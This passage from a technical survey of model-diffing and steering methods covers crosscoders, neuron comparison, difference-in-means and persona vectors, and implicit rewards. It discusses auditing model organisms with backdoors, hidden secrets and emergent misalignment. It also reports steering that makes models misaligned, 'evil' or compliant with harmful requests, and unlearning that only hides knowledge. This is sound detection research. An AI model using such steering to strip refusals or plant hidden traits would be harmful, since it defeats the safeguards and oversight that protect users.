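Ten out of ten is a generous count, because the evidence from two of the organisms is mixed. In the cat organism, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. Adding the latent to the base model made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. The texts that activated the latent most strongly contained cat words and number patterns like those in the training lists, so the latent may represent the format of the training data as much as a love of cats. In the guessing-game organism, steering made the model more cautious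 and more likely to speak in riddles, but it never produced the secret word, "gold". That word appeared only in the texts that activated the latent.

The results from the misaligned organisms are more convincing. Adding one latent to the base model made it misaligned too. In the organisms trained on bad medical advice, steering often produced risky financial suggestions or other harmful advice rather than medical advice. A latent for the training topic would have produced medical text, so this one probably represents something broader. Adding a separate latent made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. Averaging the activation difference over all texts would have merged the changes in misalignment and refusal into one vector.

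The team also compared their results with ADL's best published scores on each type of organism. They gave GPT-5.2 two steered answers and the texts that most activated a latent, and had it infer the purpose of the training. Delta-Crosscoder roughly matched ADL on the false claims and the misaligned models, both methods scored perfectly on the guessing game, and ADL did better on the cat organism.

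The paper presents Delta-Crosscoder as the more efficient method because it doesn't need an investigator to question the model. That advantage looks small, since ADL's investigator did nearly as well without asking any questions. ADL also requires no training, while each Delta-Crosscoder was trained on about 200 million tokens. An auditor who only wants the topic of a narrow fine-tune should probably start with ADL. These organisms are also easy test cases. Minder and colleagues suspect that narrow training leaves an unusually readable trace because the model overfits.

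A tool built to detect small differences might also report ones that don't exist. To check this, the team applied it to two identical copies of a Llama model. The relative lengths of the reserved latents all stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal, and none of the latents passed the steering test. This is reassuring, but identical models have no activation difference that could produce a false finding. A harder test would use a model fine-tuned on ordinary text, whose activations would differ from the base model's without any planted trait.

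### Reserving latents for unrelated models

Subtracting activations makes sense only if each entry means the same thing in both models. Models with different architectures may not even have the same number of entries. Jiralerspong and Bricken designed their crosscoder with reserved latents, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, for this case. With a set $A$ reserved for one model, a set $B$ for the other and a shared set $S$, it rebuilds the activations as

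$$\tilde h^{A} = \sum_{j\in A\cup S} f_j\,d_j^{A}, \qquad \tilde h^{B} = \sum_{j\in B\cup S} f_j\,d_j^{B}$$

Errors in reconstructing model B don't affect the latents in $A$, so training can't turn those latents into shared ones. An ordinary crosscoder doesn't prevent this. In one trained on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, even the latents most specific to one model kept a direction in the other.

The method also depends on each shared latent representing the same concept in both models. To test this, the researchers took a steering vector for sycophancy in Llama, found without a crosscoder, and identified the shared latents whose Llama directions were closest to it. They then combined those latents' Qwen directions, weighting each by how close the match was. The resulting vector made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way, which is good evidence that the matching works for at least one trait.

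Besides the two political latents described earlier, the Qwen set contained narrower ones for China's positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and "debt trap" diplomacy. A second comparison paired OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further. The DeepSeek model also had a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. GPT-OSS-20B had one latent that made it identify itself as ChatGPT and another that controlled refusals on copyright grounds.

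The copyright latent is the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to look for political differences, but they hadn't known about the copyright difference. When they turned the latent up, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. When they turned it down, the model tried to reproduce copyrighted texts but mostly made them up. The latent evidently controls refusal rather than the model's memory of the texts.

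They checked these latents with the linear map described earlier, here called $T$, which translates a direction $d$ in one model into a direction $Td$ in the other. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects of steering with the two directions were, from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was

$$6 - \text{similarity}$$

The main political, copyright and identity latents all scored 5, the maximum. In a larger sample from the Llama and Qwen comparison, the reserved latents clustered near 5, while many of the supposedly exclusive latents from an ordinary crosscoder scored 1.

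They also steered the models on 30 prompts for each main latent. Adding the American exceptionalism latent steadily raised Llama's rating for that view, but Qwen's stayed at 20%, the bottom of the scale. When the prompts were about other countries, Llama's answers still turned to American superiority and Qwen's to the Chinese Communist Party, so neither latent is about national pride or propaganda in general.

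### What "exclusive" means without a common starting point

A fine-tuned model can be compared with the model it was trained from, so a latent found only in the fine-tuned model at least suggests something that training changed. Llama and Qwen have no common checkpoint, so a difference between them could come from their data, architectures, training methods or chance. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about which.

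They also use "exclusive" only to describe how a model represents something. They claim that Qwen has a direction for agreeing with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and that Llama has no direction that corresponds to it linearly. Llama may still have learned what those positions are.

Even this narrower claim depends on the quality of the map. Training chooses $T$ to minimise the average squared error, so $T$ will be most accurate for directions that are active often. A direction active on one token in 100,000 contributes almost nothing to the average, so the map could send it to the wrong place without raising the error much. The latent would then score 5 even if the other model had its own version. Researchers could check this by looking for the trait in Llama directly, contrasting examples of answers that do and don't follow the party's positions. If this produced a vector that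 steered Llama towards those positions, the latent would be much less exclusive than its score suggests.

### Comparing the models neuron by neuron

Each of these tools learns its own directions, and its design influences which ones it finds. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, avoids this by comparing the neurons that the models already have.

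A neuron here is a unit inside a layer that computes one number $a$, its activation, and adds $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the model's running total. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the base model. The change in what one neuron contributes is

$$a^{\text{ft}}w^{\text{ft}} - a^{\text{base}}w^{\text{base}} = (a^{\text{ft}} - a^{\text{base}})\,w^{\text{base}} + a^{\text{ft}}(w^{\text{ft}} - w^{\text{base}})$$

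The term with $a^{\text{ft}} - a^{\text{base}}$ comes from changes in when or how strongly the neuron is active. The term with $w^{\text{ft}} - w^{\text{base}}$ comes from changes in what the neuron writes when it is active.

Shone and Dunlap examined model organisms with backdoors, emergent misalignment (broad misalignment after narrow training) and traits learned from unrelated data such as number lists. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If so, fine-tuning should mostly change when neurons are active and how strongly. Crosscoders leave open whether fine-tuning creates new concepts or uses old ones in new places, and this conclusion favours the second possibility. But model organisms usually get little training, and a model that has gone through long reinforcement learning could be different.

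The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, including with methods that work from the weights. It is less clear how much they add to methods that need less compute, such as ADL. In related tests on single models, hand-picked neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons are therefore a competitive tool that needs no training.

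The same work shows how the name "unlearning" can mislead researchers about what a difference contains. Developers use unlearning to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in public models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In those models, the difference between before and after unlearning would contain a mechanism for withholding facts that the model still has, rather than the forgotten knowledge.

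Researchers had largely given up on single neurons because many respond to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that it helps to look at what a neuron writes as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and to one about who wrote the fourth Gospel (John), and it adds "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

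Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, reached a similar view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is an easy test. But they also found that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

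A bigger problem for diffing is that information is spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap say that changing a single fact usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons tend to represent related concepts. A trait could likewise consist of thousands of changes, each too small to notice.

### Which differences each method can find

The published scores don't rank these methods reliably, so their designs are a better guide to what each one is likely to find. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* makes the same complaint about the scores of diffing methods for finding backdoors, because different teams tested them on different organisms, with different reference models and measures.

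| Method | Favours | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | Shared concepts, and exclusive ones that are active often | Small or rare changes |
| Autoencoder trained on the chat model | Concepts prominent in the chat model | Old concepts used in new contexts |
| Diff-SAE | Differences that recur across many tokens | Whether a concept is new or only stronger, and constant shifts |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Small, consistent changes from narrow training | Traits that ordinary prompts rarely bring out |
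| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | Directions with no linear counterpart in the other model | Finer differences, if it reserves few latents |
| Neuron comparison | Changes in how existing neurons are used | Changes spread thinly over many neurons, and changes in attention |

The entry for the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder comes from experiments that reserved 1% or 3% of the latents instead of 5%. The crosscoder still found the two main political latents but missed some of the narrower ones about China. The last row mentions attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, because it also adds to the running total without passing through these neurons.

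The choice of text limits every trained tool in the table. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the text, the two models' activations may hardly differ, and the tool has almost nothing to learn from. Delta-Crosscoder's generated answers help only if ordinary prompts bring out the behaviour. The weights contain the backdoor even when the text lacks the trigger, so an auditor could use changes in the neurons' weights to guess the trigger. A diff-SAE trained on text containing that guess could then show what the trigger does.

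## Steering vectors from contrasting examples

A steering vector is computed by comparing a single model's activations on two sets of texts, much as model diffing compares two models. The weights are the same on both sides, so none of the difference comes from training. But the vector can pick up any difference between the two sets of texts. In experiments in 2026, some vectors that researchers had named after something else turned out to contain topics, answer labels and question formats.

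### The difference-in-means vector

Suppose researchers have a set of texts $P$ that show a trait and a set $N$ that don't. At a chosen layer, the model computes an activation $h(x)$ for each text $x$. The difference-in-means vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} h(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} h(x)$$

To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of $v$ to its activations while it generates text. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) traces this approach back to a method that subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for another. A later method, Contrastive Activation Addition, averages the differences over many pairs of prompts. Averaging reduces the differences that vary randomly from pair to pair and keeps the consistent ones.

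A simple model shows how much of a confound remains. Let $u$ be the direction of the trait and $w$ the direction of some topic, such as food. If each text adds $u$ when it shows the trait and $w$ when it is about food, then

$$v \approx u + (g_P - g_N)\,w$$

where $g_P$ and $g_N$ are the shares of food texts in the two sets. If 90% of the texts with the trait are about food and 20% of the others are, the vector contains 0.7 units of food. If the shares are equal, the topic cancels, even if every text is about food. In practice, according to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), the two sets often differ in length, syntax, answer format and the framing of the task.

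The way researchers average also affects the result. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) pools the tokens of all the answers, so an answer of 300 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 30. Averaging within each answer first would give every answer the same weight. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) argues that a few tokens dominate such averages, which then represent particular words more than the theme of the texts. It instead weights the examples, using an estimate of how much each one would raise the model's probability of completing a sentence with the concept, such as "striding giraffe" instead of "soaring cloud".

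Hiramatsu and colleagues try to split a finished vector into its parts. They match each activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from the negative texts, subtract, and train a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. In a vector made from unsafe and safe conversations, they found components for refusing requests, even though refusal is nearly the opposite of unsafe behaviour. A plausible reason is that the unsafe conversations included harmful requests as well as harmful answers, and a chat model may represent refusal whenever it reads a harmful request. Removing these components from the vector changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

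### How steering relates to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes weights, but it affects a model's answers by changing the activations. If a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, then after an update

$$(W + \Delta W)h = Wh + \Delta W h$$

The update adds $\Delta W h$ to the layer's output, and steering could add the same thing directly. But $\Delta W h$ changes with the input, while a steering vector is the same for every token. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning only a layer's constant term is an exception, because it adds a fixed vector every time, as steering does.

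Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out the relationship for the type of layer that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use. For small changes, shifting the activation that enters the layer's feed-forward part can reproduce all but one term of a weight update's effect. The missing term comes from changes to the last matrix, so a shift has to come after that matrix to include it. The ideal shift is

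$$\delta h = h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}$$

This is the same activation difference that diffing tools analyse. Adila and colleagues trained small add-ons that calculate a shift from each activation. On average, the add-ons came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with only 0.04% as many trained parameters. The result supports the idea that activation differences capture most of what fine-tuning does. But the shifts depend on the input, so the result doesn't show that one fixed vector could do the same.

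Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, go in the other direction and turn a steering vector into a weight edit. Let $\bar s$ be the steering vector scaled to length 1, and let $\mu$ be the average input to the matrix $W$ on the contrasting examples. The matrix has singular values $\sigma_i$, each with an input direction $v_i$. The edit is

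$$\Delta W = \alpha\,\bar s\,q^\top, \qquad q = \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(\mu^\top v_i)\,\sigma_i v_i$$

For an input $x$, the edited matrix adds $\alpha(q^\top x)\,\bar s$ to the output, so the output always moves along the steering vector, by an amount that depends on the input. The signs make $q^\top\mu$ positive, so the output for the average input moves towards the trait. Before scaling by $\alpha$, the edit and $W$ have the same overall size, $\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$. If two edits use the same $\mu$, adding them is the same as adding their steering vectors.

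Perin and colleagues compared this training-free task vector with ordinary steering and with a task vector from fine-tuning. For each method, they chose the setting that raised the trait most while the answers stayed coherent. These are the results for making Llama 3.1 8B evil, with the trait scored by a language model:

| Method | Evil (0–100) | General knowledge (%) | School maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
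| Unedited model | 0.0 | 68.3 | 77.1 |
| Steering vector | 14.1 | 67.3 | 75.8 |
| Training-free task vector | 63.3 | 68.3 | 76.4 |
| Fine-tuned task vector | 95.6 | 65.2 | 60.0 |

The training-free edit had a much stronger effect than steering and did less damage than the fine-tuned vector. But it inherits whatever the steering vector contains, so a confound in the examples would become a permanent part of the model.

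### A topic inside the vector

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a confound to their examples to measure the harm it caused. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark with concepts such as dog training, and grouped its instructions into five topics. They then built two sets of examples of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

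From each set they made a mean-based vector by subtracting the average of all the concepts' means from the target concept's mean activation. AxBench scores each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, then combines the three scores. With the skewed examples, the combined score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The cosine between the vector and the topic direction reached 0.849, so the topic direction accounted for about 72% of the vector's squared length.

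If researchers know the topic direction, they can remove it from $v$. The corrected vector, $v - (u_g^\top v)u_g$, where $u_g$ is a unit vector in that direction, scored 0.583. But researchers usually don't know which confounds their examples contain, so Xenos and colleagues use the data for the other concepts to find directions that are probably incidental.

They first measure how far the examples of each concept $c$ spread from the overall mean $\mu_G$ in every direction:

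$$S_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_i (h_{c,i}-\mu_G)(h_{c,i}-\mu_G)^\top$$

For the target concept $t$, they subtract the average spread of the other concepts, multiplied by a chosen weight $r$:

$$A_t = S_t - r\,\overline{S}_{\text{other}}$$

The leading eigenvectors of $A_t$ are the directions in which the target's examples lie far from the overall mean and the others' examples don't. The method keeps the top $k$ of them as the columns of a matrix $W_t$ and projects the original vector onto them:

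$$v_t = W_t W_t^\top(\mu_t - \mu_G)$$

The projection keeps the part of the vector that lies along those directions and discards the rest.

It would partly repair the "kindness vector" (3, 4) from the earlier example, which was 36% kindness and 64% length. Suppose all the kind answers lie at (3, 4) from the overall mean. Suppose also that the average squared distance of the other answers from the mean is 1 along the kindness axis and 40 along the length axis, with no correlation between the two. With $r=1$,

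$$A_t = \begin{pmatrix}9&12\\12&16\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&40\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}8&12\\12&-24\end{pmatrix}$$

The leading eigenvector points along (3, 1). Projecting (3, 4) onto it gives (3.9, 1.3), which is 90% kindness by squared length.

This works only because the other answers vary so much in length. If their average squared distance were 1 along both axes, the leading eigenvector would be (3, 4) and the projection would change nothing. The method cannot detect that length is a confound unless length also varies in the data for other concepts.

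In the planted-topic experiment, the projected vector scored 0.543 with the skewed examples, and its cosine with the topic direction was only 0.071. The projection recovered most of the lost score without topic labels. On AxBench's ordinary data, it raised the score of plain difference-in-means vectors by 0.28 to 0.36 points in three models, which suggests that such vectors commonly contain unwanted material. The researchers tuned $k$ and $r$ separately for each concept, but a single default setting still beat every other steering method in 10 of 12 comparisons.

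### A preference for one answer label

Researchers sometimes use steering to repair a skill instead of adding a trait. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) examined a vector that seemed to repair logical reasoning. They gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small chat model, a statement and a possible conclusion. The model had to answer "entailment" if the conclusion followed and "contradiction" if it couldn't be true. It almost always answered "entailment", so it was nearly perfect when the conclusion followed, as in "Alice is Bob's friend" and "Bob is Alice's friend". But it missed all 4,957 contradictions, including "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to herself".

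Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the average activation on problems the model got wrong from the average on problems it got right. Adding this vector at a late layer on only the contradiction problems raised accuracy on them to 100%. But the problems the model got right were almost all entailments and the ones it got wrong were contradictions. The vector could therefore represent sound reasoning or just the difference between the two labels, and either would explain the 100% score. Checking for side effects on trivia questions wouldn't show which it represents, because their answers don't use these labels.

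Their cross-rule transfer test has four steps:

1. Find related problems that use the same labels and that the model already gets right at least 95% of the time.
2. Add the vector on all of them.
3. Measure the accuracy and count how many new errors use the label that the vector was supposed to bring out.
4. If accuracy holds, treat the vector as a repair. If it collapses and that label dominates the errors, treat the vector as a label preference.

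With the vector, accuracy on the entailment problems fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model falsely answered "contradiction" 298 times on 500 problems. Better reasoning should not lower accuracy on problems the model can already solve.

The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and Yuan and Vlachos also varied where in this output they added the vector. Adding it only during the reasoning fixed none of the contradictions, while adding it only at the final label fixed all of them. This is the clearest evidence that the vector did not improve the reasoning. On three other reasoning benchmarks, directly raising the score of the "contradiction" label, without changing any activations, also gave the same accuracy as the vector.

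Parts of the study are less convincing. By its own formula, the vector should point towards "entailment", but adding it produced "contradiction". The text also describes no strength that fixes the contradictions without ruining the entailments, yet the figures show perfect accuracy on the whole benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1, and 68% at 1.5, the strength used in the test. A label preference could produce both accuracies. If the model leaned towards "entailment" less strongly on contradictions, a small push towards the other label would correct only those, and a larger push would also flip many of the correct "entailment" answers. A weaker vector might then be useful, although it would still not be a vector for reasoning.

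The standard fix is to balance the labels among the right and wrong answers before subtracting. That was impossible here because the model answered no contradiction problems correctly.

### Question formats and languages

A vector can also work well on one kind of prompt and fail on another. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this with function vectors in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of a few of the model's attention heads. Researchers use it for steering in the same way as a difference in means, though it is calculated differently. To choose the heads, they copy each head's output from a prompt where the task is clear into one where it isn't, and keep the heads whose outputs most help the model give the right answer.

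The team extracted vectors for seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, from open questions in English, open questions in another language and multiple-choice questions in English. For the same relation, vectors from open questions were almost perpendicular to vectors from multiple-choice questions. Vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90, so the format influenced the direction more than the relation did.

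The researchers also built "concept vectors" from attention heads whose outputs are similar whenever the relation is the same, regardless of format. They added both kinds of vector to Llama 3.1 70B as it completed "salty →" in a prompt that mixed opposites with translations into French. The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most, with the rise in percentage points.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
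|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions, French | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet". The French function vector encoded both the relation and the language, and the multiple-choice vector mainly encoded a tendency to start answers with a bracket.

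In all four models that the team tested, the top five heads for function vectors and for concept vectors did not overlap. Function vectors were stronger when the format matched, while concept vectors transferred better but usually had smaller effects. Choosing components by how strongly they drive behaviour selected for the format here as well as the concept, so it doesn't guarantee a purer representation of the concept.

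Language also affects vectors for character traits. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) made vectors for a chatbot's assistant character in many languages and compared them with the English one. The average cosine was 0.918 for languages with plenty of training text, 0.860 for a middle group and 0.713 for languages with little. The vectors in the last group were also only about half as long. Even a cosine of 0.713 indicates that the vectors have much in common, but a monitor that uses the English vector would miss more in those languages.

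### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automated difference in means for character traits such as evil and sycophancy, so that the procedure needs only a description of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. A language model writes instructions that call for the trait and others that call for its opposite. The model under study answers the same questions under both sets of instructions. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and researchers discard answers that don't fit. They average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer and subtract one group's mean from the other's.

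Using the same questions on both sides balances the topics well, but the instructions still differ. One group of answers comes from a model told to act evil, so the vector may partly represent playing a role. The judge may add another bias by keeping the most obvious displays of the trait, which are probably also the most theatrical.

Persona vectors are relevant to model diffing because researchers use them to predict what fine-tuning will do. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a measure called the projection difference. For a prompt $x$ with training answer $y$, researchers also take the base model's own answer $y'$ and calculate

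$$\big(h(x,y) - h(x,y')\big)\cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

A positive result means the training answer lies further in the trait's direction than the answer the model would have written itself. If the average over a dataset is high, training on it should shift the model towards the trait. The measure also flags individual examples, including some that text-based filters miss. After training, researchers can project the activation difference between the two models onto the same vector to check whether the shift happened. According to *Where is the Mind?*, vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination predict and control the personality shifts that follow narrow fine-tuning.

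A persona vector can predict well even if it doesn't isolate the intended trait. If harmful training answers are also hostile in tone, a vector that captured only hostility would still detect them. But it could miss harmful advice in a friendly voice and flag harmless sarcasm. Datasets of polite but harmful answers and rude but helpful ones would therefore test a persona vector better than datasets where tone and content match.

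### Tone and content

The definitions that researchers give to the judge and the model already mix the two. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines sycophancy to include both praising the user and agreeing at the cost of accuracy, and it includes vivid, enthusiastic language in its definition of a passionate persona. The study finds that a small number of attention heads control such personas, and calls these heads "style modulation heads". In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), pushing models far from their usual assistant character often made them speak in a mystical, theatrical way. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors for evil and impoliteness moved in parallel during pretraining, and suggest that the two may be intertwined.

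Obvious features of style are also among the easiest to steer. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested vectors for many stylistic traits in a Qwen and a Llama model. The vectors for bullet points, step-by-step answers, formal tone and words in capital letters were among the ten most effective in both models, while other vectors had little effect or made the text incoherent. The comparison covered only stylistic traits, so it can't show whether content is harder to steer than style.

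Some persona vectors change the content of a model's answers, not just the tone. In experiments by Perin and colleagues, steering raised Llama's hallucination score from 17 to 62, while its accuracy on the general knowledge test fell by less than one point. The vector seems to have made the model more likely to invent facts in open-ended answers, with little effect on its general knowledge.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses a design that can distinguish a change in a model's decisions from a change in its tone. Steered models play games such as the Dictator Game, in which a player decides how much money to share. A judge rates how strongly the wording of each answer expresses the trait being steered, and a separate step extracts the amount shared. A vector that changed only the tone would raise the rating without changing the amount. Most studies of persona vectors report only a judge's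 rating of the text, which can't distinguish a model that has become more generous from one that describes the same decision more warmly.

### When difference in means is enough

Carefully matched pairs can remove many of these confounds without any projection. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses 100 pairs of sentences for each concept, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The sentences in each pair differ only in the final word, so the subject, length and grammar cancel out. The vector could still represent that word instead of the emotion. However, the study also makes vectors from pairs of images that differ only in the concept, and finds that steering vectors work across text and images, whereas a vector that represented only the word "happy" should have little effect on an image.

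The planted-topic experiment also supports balancing. The mean-based vector from the natural mix of topics scored 0.565, almost as high as the 0.583 that researchers got from skewed examples by removing the topic explicitly. In Gemma 2 9B, plain difference-in-means vectors did better than a written instruction at producing truthful answers, personality traits and emotions, but this advantage didn't hold across all three models.

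Persona vectors can also transfer across training checkpoints and elicitation formats. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them from checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published copies from throughout its pretraining. Vectors taken after only 0.22% of pretraining could already steer the model, and vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model. They elicited the evil persona through descriptions, dialogues and stories, and the vectors from each format also worked on the others, unlike the function vectors for open and multiple-choice questions. But in a second model, Apertus 8B, evil vectors from earlier checkpoints had almost no effect on the chat version.

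The earliest usable vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but steering with them still produced the same trait. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that two vectors represent a trait in the same way, though it does suggest that the base model had a usable direction for the trait before chat training. If so, a difference between the base and chat models along that direction would be a change in how strongly the model expresses a trait it already had.

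A failed extraction is harder to interpret, because the procedure needs answers that show the trait, and a model may refuse to write them. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that a vector from a related fine-tuned model could recover a direction that the standard procedure had failed to extract.

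## Output probability differences read as rewards

Researchers can also compare two models using only their output probabilities. The log of the ratio between the probabilities the models assign to an answer shows which model is more likely to give the answer and by how much. Under one common kind of training, this log-ratio equals the reward used in training, up to a scale factor and a term that depends only on the prompt. Researchers therefore call it the implicit reward, and some use it to find out what training taught a model to prefer.

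### From a reward to a log-ratio

In reinforcement learning, many developers penalise a model for moving away from a reference model, usually the base model, and measure the distance by KL divergence. For a prompt $x$, training then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model is

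$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the first equation for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term is the same for every $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The solved equation is the one that Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, use for the implicit reward:

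$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when researchers compare two of those answers, but not when they compare answers to different prompts. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and $\beta$ is 1. If the base model is right 90% of the time on an easy question, $\log Z$ is 0.93, and a right answer has a log-ratio of only 0.07. If it is right 10% of the time on a hard question, $\log Z$ is 0.16, and a right answer has a log-ratio of 0.84. The reward is the same for both right answers, but there is less room to raise the probability of a right answer on the easy question.

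The formula also explains why the base model has so much influence. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor, so an answer that started near zero needs a very large reward to become common. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes training with a KL penalty as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution, and finds that this distribution strongly affects the outcome.

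Real training only approximates the optimum, and some developers leave out the penalty. Yang and colleagues set its coefficient to zero in their experiments. Researchers can still compute the log-ratio for such a model, but the derivation no longer connects it to the reward the developers used.

### Any two models define a reward

The derivation also works in reverse. Take any two models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and define a reward as $r = \beta\log(\pi_2/\pi_1)$. Then

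$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_1(y|x)\,\frac{\pi_2(y|x)}{\pi_1(y|x)} = \sum_y \pi_2(y|x) = 1$$

and $\pi_2$ is exactly the model that ideal training of $\pi_1$ on this reward would produce. The only condition is that $\pi_1$ gives some probability, however small, to everything that $\pi_2$ can output. Neither model needs to descend from the other. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, use this to ask what reward would turn Google's Gemma into Meta's Llama, although nobody ever trained one from the other.

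An implicit reward is a log-ratio of two models' probabilities, so its existence is not evidence that either model was trained with a reward. A model fine-tuned to imitate cake recipes has an implicit reward relative to its base, and so does a model that differs from another only in its random seed. The log-ratio includes every confound that affects the probabilities, although the word "reward" makes it sound like a goal.

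### Longer answers score higher

A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the log-ratio is a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi_2(y|x)}{\pi_1(y|x)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_2(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_1(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

If the average token adds 0.02 to the reward, a 300-token answer scores 6 and a 100-token answer scores 2, even if they are equally good.

Yang and colleagues show this happening in a maths model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. They sampled 32 solutions to one problem from AIME, an American school competition, and added up each solution's log-ratios relative to the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. In every solution, the total rose with the number of tokens, and longer solutions tended to end with higher totals. Wrong solutions are usually longer than right ones in reasoning tasks, so this score can favour wrong answers. The evidence is a plot for one problem, and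 the paper doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

There is a mathematical reason to expect the same elsewhere. When the tuned model writes the answer, the expected log-ratio at each token is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is never negative, so the total rises on average as the answer gets longer, whatever its content. When the base model writes the answer, the expected log-ratio is negative, so longer answers tend to score lower. Researchers who score a mixture of answers from both models may be measuring which model wrote each answer and how long it is.

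Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for length only if tokens early and late in an answer behave alike. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) finds that a single model's log-probabilities rise steadily through a response, so longer responses score higher even on average per token. Log-ratios could have the opposite problem, because two models often differ most at the start of an answer. Suppose the first 20 tokens contribute 0.2 each and the rest 0.01. A 300-token answer then has a higher total than a 100-token answer (6.8 against 4.8) but a lower average (0.023 against 0.048). Comparing answers of similar length avoids having to choose between the total and the average.

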